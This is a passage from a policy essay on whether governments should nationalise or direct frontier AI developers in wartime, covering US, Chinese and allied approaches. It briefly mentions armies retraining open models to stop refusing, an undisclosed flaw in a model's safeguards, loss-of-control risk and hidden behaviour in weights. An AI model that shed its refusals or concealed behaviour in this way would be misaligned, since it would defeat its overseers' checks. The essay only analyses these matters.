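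The Iran war provides little evidence about the fourth trigger because Iran has no frontier models. A war with China could combine several triggers, and the milder measures of 2026 might then be too slow.

### A rule for the decision

A simple rule makes the choice easier to analyse. Let *p* be the chance that contracts and orders fail to deliver what the government needs, *L* the loss if they do, and *C* the cost of a takeover in lost staff, delay, compensation and litigation. Direct control pays when:

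*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, control is worthwhile only when *p* is above 20 per cent. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, as nobody has measured any of the three terms.

The government should estimate *p* on the assumption that it has already tried the cheaper remedies. Suppose a failure would cost 100, an ordinary contract has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and a priority order that costs 2 would cut this to 10 per cent. The order has a total expected cost of 12 and a takeover costs 20, so the government should issue the order. If it compared the takeover only with the contract, which has an expected loss of 30, it would wrongly choose the takeover.

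| Illustrative case | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *C* | Does control pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime dispute, several suppliers | 30% | 10 | 3 | 20 | No |
| Major war, several willing suppliers | 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Major war, one adequate supplier, which resists | 50% | 100 | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| One resisting supplier, but an open model is nearly as good | 50% | 20 | 10 | 20 | No |
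| One resisting supplier, but the government holds a recent copy of its model | 50% | 30 | 15 | 20 | No |
| One resisting supplier, but most of its key researchers would leave | 50% | 100 | 50 | 60 | No |

War mainly raises *L*, and it could raise or lower the other terms. Patriotism might make a company less likely to refuse and its staff more likely to stay. But a war over Taiwan would make shortages more likely, and any delay during a takeover would do more damage while troops were fighting.

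Having rival suppliers greatly lowers *p* if they fail independently. If three suppliers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 per cent. This reasoning applies to refusals, since one company's objections need not spread to the others, but not to a chip shortage, which would hit all three at once.

Open models and government-held copies lower *L* because the military would still have a model to run. *L* rises again as these models age, unless the government keeps getting new versions.

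A takeover would not remove every risk of failure. If a chance *q* of failure remains, the rule becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, so a *q* of 10 per cent raises the threshold for *p* from 20 to 30 per cent. A takeover deals well with a company's refusal, but it makes no new chips and could make technical failures more common if good engineers left. A government worried mainly about shortages therefore has a weak case for a takeover, even in a major war.

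### How a takeover could destroy what it takes

The most detailed account of *C* is a thought experiment by jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove Claude's refusals. Staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the reorganisation slows teams that had nothing to do with the order. Investors then worry about political risk, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has already agreed to buy.

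In jhallard's scenario, the government rescues an AI company in exchange for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, customers move to better products, and the state ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier. The scenario rests on the claim that a few researchers' unwritten knowledge separates a leading developer from an average one. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up when jhallard wrote.

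Events in 2026 tested only the beginning of this story. jhallard expected the threat of government involvement alone to start cutting off a company's funding, but Anthropic had a record share listing about nine months after the Pentagon blacklisted it. The government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, the step that triggers the resignations in the story.

jhallard also thinks that researchers' leverage is shrinking because every frontier developer is trying to automate its own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure. One run by 15 executives who oversee automated research looks more like a defence contractor, and governments know how to handle those. In the illustration, if automation cut *C* from 20 to 5, the threshold for *p* would fall from 20 to 5 per cent. More capable models would probably raise *L* at the same time. A takeover could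 therefore become more attractive even if the developers were no less cooperative than before.

The rule describes what would be worthwhile, but officials may not follow it. Investors, customers and later governments would bear much of *C*, while the officials in charge would take the blame for a military failure. Those officials might therefore act well below the threshold.

### The case for control

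Assured supply is the argument for direct control most closely tied to military demand. It is also the need that governments can most easily meet without direct control while several companies have good models. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalization without a change of ownership, though she notes that whether it would work in practice is disputed.

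Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft is enough to require a government project. He argues that an American lead is worth nothing if China can copy the weights, and he doubts that any private company can withstand a determined state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and calls all the frontier developers "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more measured finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop theft by a motivated state without government help.

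Intelligence agencies could, however, vet a developer's staff, guard its buildings and warn it of attacks without controlling the company or choosing its products. The government's own security record is also poor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) counts 159 successful intrusions into the Energy Department's systems between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons.

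The argument from democracy is stronger. Aschenbrenner points out that to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check, people rely on elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than letting companies own arsenals too. He trusts those safeguards more than a chief executive or a nonprofit board. This is persuasive if AI becomes a weapon on that scale, but much less so for a model that summarises intelligence reports. He also warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same reasoning weakens his argument, because a president with that system would need fewer officers, leaving fewer people who could refuse an illegal order.

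Finally, a single project could slow a dangerous race. Competing companies have reason to skimp on safety tests, whereas one project that was well ahead could, in Aschenbrenner's words, "spend some of our lead" on making its models safe. This would work only if the project were ahead of foreign rivals and its leaders were willing to give up some of that advantage.

### Whether one project would be safer

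Researchers who have compared private development with a single national project mostly find that centralising AI replaces some dangers with others. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ranks private companies, a US national project, and a joint project of the United States, its allies and leading companies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risks of several scenarios, including a US national project and lightly regulated private development. The two papers' categories match only roughly, and all the ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

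| Danger | Belfield's ranking, safest first | Barnett and Scher's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | National, allied, private | Not rated separately |
| Accident or loss of control | Allied, national, private | High for both private and national |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Not ranked separately | High for private, low for national |
| Abuse of power by whoever runs the AI | Allied, private, national | Medium for private, high for national |
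| War or instability between states | Allied, private, national | Medium for private, high for national |

Belfield ranks a national project worst on misuse, while Barnett and Scher rate its misuse risk as low, because they mean different things by the word. Belfield is worried about the state misusing its own AI, while Barnett and Scher are thinking of outsiders who get hold of a dangerous model. Both ratings can be right, since a national project would keep AI away from more people and give its leaders more power.

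Barnett and Scher do not think a national project would be better at keeping the AI itself under human control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction unless development stops, and they favour an international system able to halt development. Belfield prefers the allied project, which he ranks first on five of his seven criteria and last on feasibility. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and get access in return. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

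Secrecy would weaken outside checks. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic could show that eight other models were able to do the same exploit task. A single classified project might have no outside company to find such a flaw and no rival models for comparison. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, a precedent that Aschenbrenner says the country should avoid. He suggests Senate confirmation for the AI project's key officials.

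Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but proposes safeguards in case it happens. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new training runs. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause, and one team would measure risks while another managed them. Staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve each concern as well as record it. These rules would make a project safer in peacetime, but in a war, a president who believed the enemy was about to overtake the United States would press hard to override the board, and Congress might let him.

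A rival government would also respond to a takeover. The Cairo Review warns that Washington and Beijing each see the other's ties to its developers as proof of militarisation. Chinese analysts already cite Anthropic engineers' work inside the National Security Agency as evidence. A declared national project would remove any doubt in China, and could prompt the Chinese effort that the project's supporters wanted to beat. China may already assume that American developers work for the state, in which case a formal takeover would change less.

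### Company leaders and officials

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp of Palantir warned that the industry would bring nationalization on itself if it took people's office jobs and also rejected the military. His warning also promotes Palantir's business, since the company sells software to the military. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied to Karp, "Good point".

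At about the same time, Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said no when asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI. "We control which models we deploy," she explained, according to a post on the technology forum SoylentNews. Less than four months later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Developers may also be making the case for government control. The Cairo Review argues that each time company leaders compare AI to nuclear weapons, they strengthen the argument that private companies should not own it. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang rejects the comparison because his company's chips also run video games and medical imaging. He has a commercial interest in avoiding weapons-style controls, but his objection is reasonable.

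President Trump has talked more about shares in AI companies and their profits than about controlling the companies. In June he said that government stakes could make AI "almost" a partnership with the public, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders were not far apart on economics. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* describes Sanders's plan for a public fund to hold 50 per cent of the big AI companies and give the public a say in the technology's future. A voting stake of that size could give the government control, unlike the 5 per cent that OpenAI suggested. At the valuation used for OpenAI's offer, half of the company would be worth about $426 billion.

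In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. In his follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, so that part of his plan would probably fail in court. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control and that the country should reject them again.

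### Nationalization in the Blackburn draft

Nationalization has also appeared in proposed legislation. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a discussion draft on 18 March 2026. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as a single federal rulebook for AI. The Cairo Review reports that the draft refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but her office's summary of the draft, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, doesn't mention the idea.

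The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for government oversight, including nationalization, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The department could propose a takeover but would gain no power to carry one out. Hawley and Blumenthal defend planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

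The clause is about dangerous AI and does not mention military supply. Its definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one because a system would not have to be smarter than people to qualify. It would qualify if it could work autonomously for long periods, match people on most mental tasks, and potentially alter itself in ways that might escape human control.

The testing requirement in both texts could have a more immediate effect. Developers would have to join the testing programme before releasing an advanced model, and give the department its weights on request. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The government wants the weights for testing, and neither the bill nor the summary of Blackburn's draft permits the military to use them. But once the government had the weights, Congress would only have to change the permitted use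 to let the military use them. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that each extra copy gives foreign spies another target.

### Paying for open models

A government could instead pay for open models, which the military and its contractors could download and adapt without a developer's consent. Outside researchers could look for faults in the models. The developers would keep their staff and other products, so the government would avoid most of *C*.

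An enemy could also download a published model. Aschenbrenner argues that publishing the best models would give them to terrorists and to China, which might build more data centres to run them, but he expects older models to remain open. Paying developers to publish a model some months after its release would limit the danger, although even an older model might be very good at hacking. The military would still need a closed model for tasks where a few months' lead mattered.

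Cost is another problem. On the trend Belfield described in 2024, a single frontier training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and its data centre about ten times as much. Blackburn's draft would set up a shared computing resource for researchers, but the resource would rely on equipment donated by agencies and companies, which is unlikely to be enough for a frontier model. India instead gives domestic developers public money and computing, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return, according to Kalash. The United States could offer similar support in return for published weights rather than shares.

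## China and states that depend on foreign models

The American disputes all involve developers subject to US law. China also has advanced developers, and its government has powers to direct them that no American president has. Most other states have no frontier developer. Their armed forces can either use American models, which the US government or the developer could withdraw, or run open models.

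### How Beijing directs companies it does not own

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Some of it works through the Communist Party, whose rules call for a branch in any company with at least three party members. The branch gives officials a channel to managers even if the state owns no shares in the company. Since 2023, developers have also had to pass a security assessment and register with the cyberspace regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. These requirements do not cover models built only for the army.

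Scarce chips give Chinese officials more leverage. State-owned companies are building large computing platforms, and China's current five-year plan calls for the government to buy computing services and for a national system to monitor and dispatch computing capacity. If the dispatch system works, officials could move military work to any data centre with room. American officials would need contracts or priority orders to do the same.

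The state is also the main investor in Chinese technology. One data firm found that state-linked investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). Foreign investors' share of Chinese venture deals by value fell from 54.8 per cent in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

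State investment does not always give the state control, however. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, first took outside investment in June 2026. It raised roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Tencent and the other commercial investors received no voting rights. A state AI fund received voting rights for only about 1 billion yuan, but Liang kept roughly 84 per cent control, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*.

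State investors then supplied about 27 per cent of a second round worth 105.5 billion yuan, up from 2 per cent of the first, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). They included China Mobile and China Telecom, but 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) reports that the new investors have no votes either. The new investors' joint holding company owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, so the state investors' share of DeepSeek is about 4.7 per cent. The Chinese government does have a vote in DeepSeek, but Liang has enough votes to override it.

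Officials have put more direct limits on staff. By May 2026 selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, reported that some of their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Rules in force since 15 September also allow exit bans on people who break technology-export rules, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

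China has a wartime requisition law of the kind that the United States let lapse in 1953. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment, premises and other materials once it has ordered a mobilisation and its own reserves fall short. Owners must comply, and the state must compensate them for losses. The law clearly covers chips and data centres. It is less clear whether it covers model weights, but a Chinese court would be very unlikely to block a wartime order on that ground. The law also obliges most working-age adults to perform defence service if called, whereas the US Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment.

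### Whether Beijing could take over its developers at once

Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalise its leading developers overnight, and in law it probably could, at least in a war. Officials could take the buildings, chips and weights within days and order the staff to stay. It is much less certain that the developers would then produce a good next model.

The main difficulty with a state takeover would be keeping researchers. CIW reports that DeepSeek raised money because researchers were leaving, and the people it names went to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. Limits on foreign travel don't stop moves between Chinese companies. If the state seized one developer, its researchers would try to join another. Seizing every developer would end the competition that drives them. The travel limits may also persuade ambitious engineers to emigrate before they become important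 enough to need permission. Even so, China would probably lose fewer staff in a takeover than the United States would, because Chinese researchers would find it harder to leave.

Private investment is a weaker restraint on seizure in China because the state already supplies so much of the capital. It still matters to DeepSeek, which raised most of its second round from non-state investors and is preparing to list its shares. Seizing DeepSeek would also frighten investors in other Chinese developers.

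In peacetime, the risk of losing foreign customers gives the Chinese government a reason not to take over its AI developers. Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025, according to CNAS's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). A takeover would give foreign governments a reason to copy the ban on DeepSeek that US agencies introduced in October 2026. That risk would matter less in a war over Taiwan, because China would lose many of those customers anyway.

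The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a major security or political incident, or if war or sanctions threatened its supply of computing. An American breakthrough or Chinese developers' reliance on foreign data centres could also lead Beijing to consider them. Even then, the Review expects compulsory government access, controlled allocation of chips and direct instructions to come before any formal seizure. That seems right, because those measures would give the state most of what it needed while the research teams kept working.

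### What Chinese military notices show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes many of its purchasing requests. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 winning organisations.

Requests for language models have become more specific since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several:

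- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model, for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. US export controls cover those chips.
- In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, draft documents, compare images and analyse flight paths.
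- Other requests concerned command of groups of uncrewed vehicles, and propaganda and "psychological attack".

The Chinese military favours DeepSeek. Reuters found it in a dozen tenders from 2025 and Qwen in only one, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of notices involving DeepSeek over six months, though the purchasing platform posts about 25,000 notices of all kinds a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds servers around Huawei's chips.

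According to the Cairo Review, there is no known evidence that the Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work. This is consistent with the notices, because a contractor can download DeepSeek's weights and build a military system without DeepSeek's help. The PLA therefore has less reason to want a takeover. It already has the current model, so a takeover would mainly give it early access to the next one.

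A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted or which company won a contract, but not whether the company delivered, the software worked or anyone used it in an operation. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot make comprehensive claims about adoption. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence, but relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model. Public notices could also understate military use, since they leave out secret programmes.

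Cheung and Lau cite specialists at a Chinese army academy who found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and warned that the company's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the evidence from Iran. No public evidence links any of these models to a combat operation.

### Running a model without its maker's consent

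In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, an open model made by the American company Meta, into a tool for intelligence work, although Meta's terms banned military use. Meta could do little except call the use unauthorised. An army that has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing requests, so the developer's objections hardly limit how the army uses it.

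The army has to accept a somewhat weaker model. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months.

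A lag of a few months can matter a great deal for hard tasks. British and American government testers examined an earlier version, Kimi K3, in July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the results, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. When given 41 flaws in a browser's software, the best closed models used about 20 of them to run arbitrary code, and Kimi K3 used none. The same lag would hardly be noticeable in summarising reports. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, so an army with an open model ready to run might lose less by using it than by waiting for a better one.

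A national force could field the hardware for Kimi K3, but a small unit could not. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Those 64 chips would draw 96 kilowatts at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, so one of the Pentagon's planned one-megawatt "data centers in a box" could run about ten copies. Each copy also needs staff who can test it, connect it to military data and repair it without the developer's help.

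Updates are the least certain part, because most of the best open models are Chinese. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's top models. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some of the most capable models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds such as two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. The draft also covers AI agents designed for national defence. Public consultation on it ended on 15 November.

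The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises easier licensing for other open-source technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also demanded "security and controllability". Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Companies are already more cautious. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' hacking abilities, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

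Western armed forces have a further reason to avoid Chinese models, because nobody can reliably find hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights. They may therefore prefer an American open model even if it is three months further behind than a Chinese one. The US government could also limit access to Chinese open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies protested in July after reports that it might. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights on their own machines, with enough chips to run them, because a government can shut down a download site as easily as a closed model's online service.

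### If Washington restricts access

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic showed that an ally can quickly lose access to an American model. British and other foreign users lost access even if they bought it through a large cloud company, because the order applied to Anthropic. The controls lasted nearly half as long as the Iran campaign, and Washington restored access for selected American organisations first. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

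A military copy on an ally's own computers would have kept working, but the ally would have received no new versions without a US licence.

If the United States and an ally fought a war together, a shortage of computing would probably be a bigger danger to the ally than a deliberate cut-off. The Pentagon could use priority orders to serve its own forces first. It can help Britain and other partners get priority from American suppliers under security-of-supply arrangements, but these were designed for military goods, and nobody has tested them on computing. They also depend on the Defense Production Act, which is due to expire on 11 December.

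The US government is more likely to cut off an ally whose war it wants to influence. In March 2025 the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate, and suspended Ukraine's access to a US government service for commercial satellite images. The administration could suspend access to a frontier model in the same way, and would not need to explain why in advance. American developers would object to losing foreign revenue, but the June order shows that their objections would not necessarily stop the government.

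### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A company can also cut off a foreign military on its own. Israel's forces relied heavily on American AI during the war in Gaza. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that their use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024.

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft reviewed its business records without opening the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the report, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Its president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled those services because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

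The effect seems to have been limited. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said that the decision would not harm military operations. Microsoft kept its other Israeli defence contracts, including cybersecurity work.

Microsoft's objection resembled Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but Microsoft had more technical control because it ran the machines. It also faced less risk of retaliation, because the Israeli government could take its business elsewhere but could not shut Microsoft out of the American defence market or threaten it with the Defense Production Act. Data storage is much the same at any large cloud company, so the unit could switch providers quickly. If it had built its daily work around one company's model, as the Pentagon had with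 Claude, switching would probably have taken months.

### How Ukraine and European states have responded

No state outside the United States and China is close to building frontier models independently. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, whereas secure capacity to run existing models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments have mostly sought independence by buying this cheaper capacity.

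| | Models | Computing | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | A national model based on Google's open Gemma | Foreign clouds, with local sites planned | Base model, chips, much of the software |
| United Kingdom | American closed models; an open national model due in late 2026 | Isambard-AI and a larger machine planned for 2030 | The best models and the chips |
| France | Mistral, a domestic developer | A classified military supercomputer | Chips |
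| European Union | Members' own choices | Large shared data centres planned | Chips |

Of the states that depend on foreign models, Ukraine has the most urgent need for AI and the least money. In late 2025 its digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar chose Google's Gemma as the base for a Ukrainian language model, which they can keep running even if Google withdraws its other services. In January 2026 Ukraine opened a secure data platform, built with Palantir, where companies train models on battlefield data to find and intercept drones. These projects reduce Ukraine's dependence on any one language model but not on American software. Ukraine's strongest bargaining asset is its battlefield data, which no ally could collect in peacetime.

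Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, enough to power about 3,300 chips under the earlier assumptions. Those chips could handle the Iran war's peak day about 22 times over at 30 per cent utilisation, or nearly four times at 5 per cent. But the machine serves researchers and would need accreditation for classified work, and Britain would still lack the weights of any closed American model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure for a country with Britain's resources is mainly diplomatic.

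France has gone furthest towards a complete domestic supply. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral that gives all the services access to the company's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry also has a supercomputer for classified AI work. A US order could not switch off Mistral's models, but it could stop deliveries of new American chips. France would also have to accept any gap in quality between Mistral's models and those of the leading American developers.

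The European Union's main contribution is computing. According to Xinhua, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres, for about €30 billion. An earlier plan gave each site about 100,000 chips, hundreds of times the number required at the peak of the Iran war. Industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. The Union also has no army, so member states would have to agree on whose military work ran first.

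An assured-access agreement would be cheaper than any of this. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if Washington breaks the agreement. The United Arab Emirates has negotiated access to American chips, but had to accept US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. An agreement may also fail to reassure allies. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny access in a crisis, and Europe still spent billions of euros on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.
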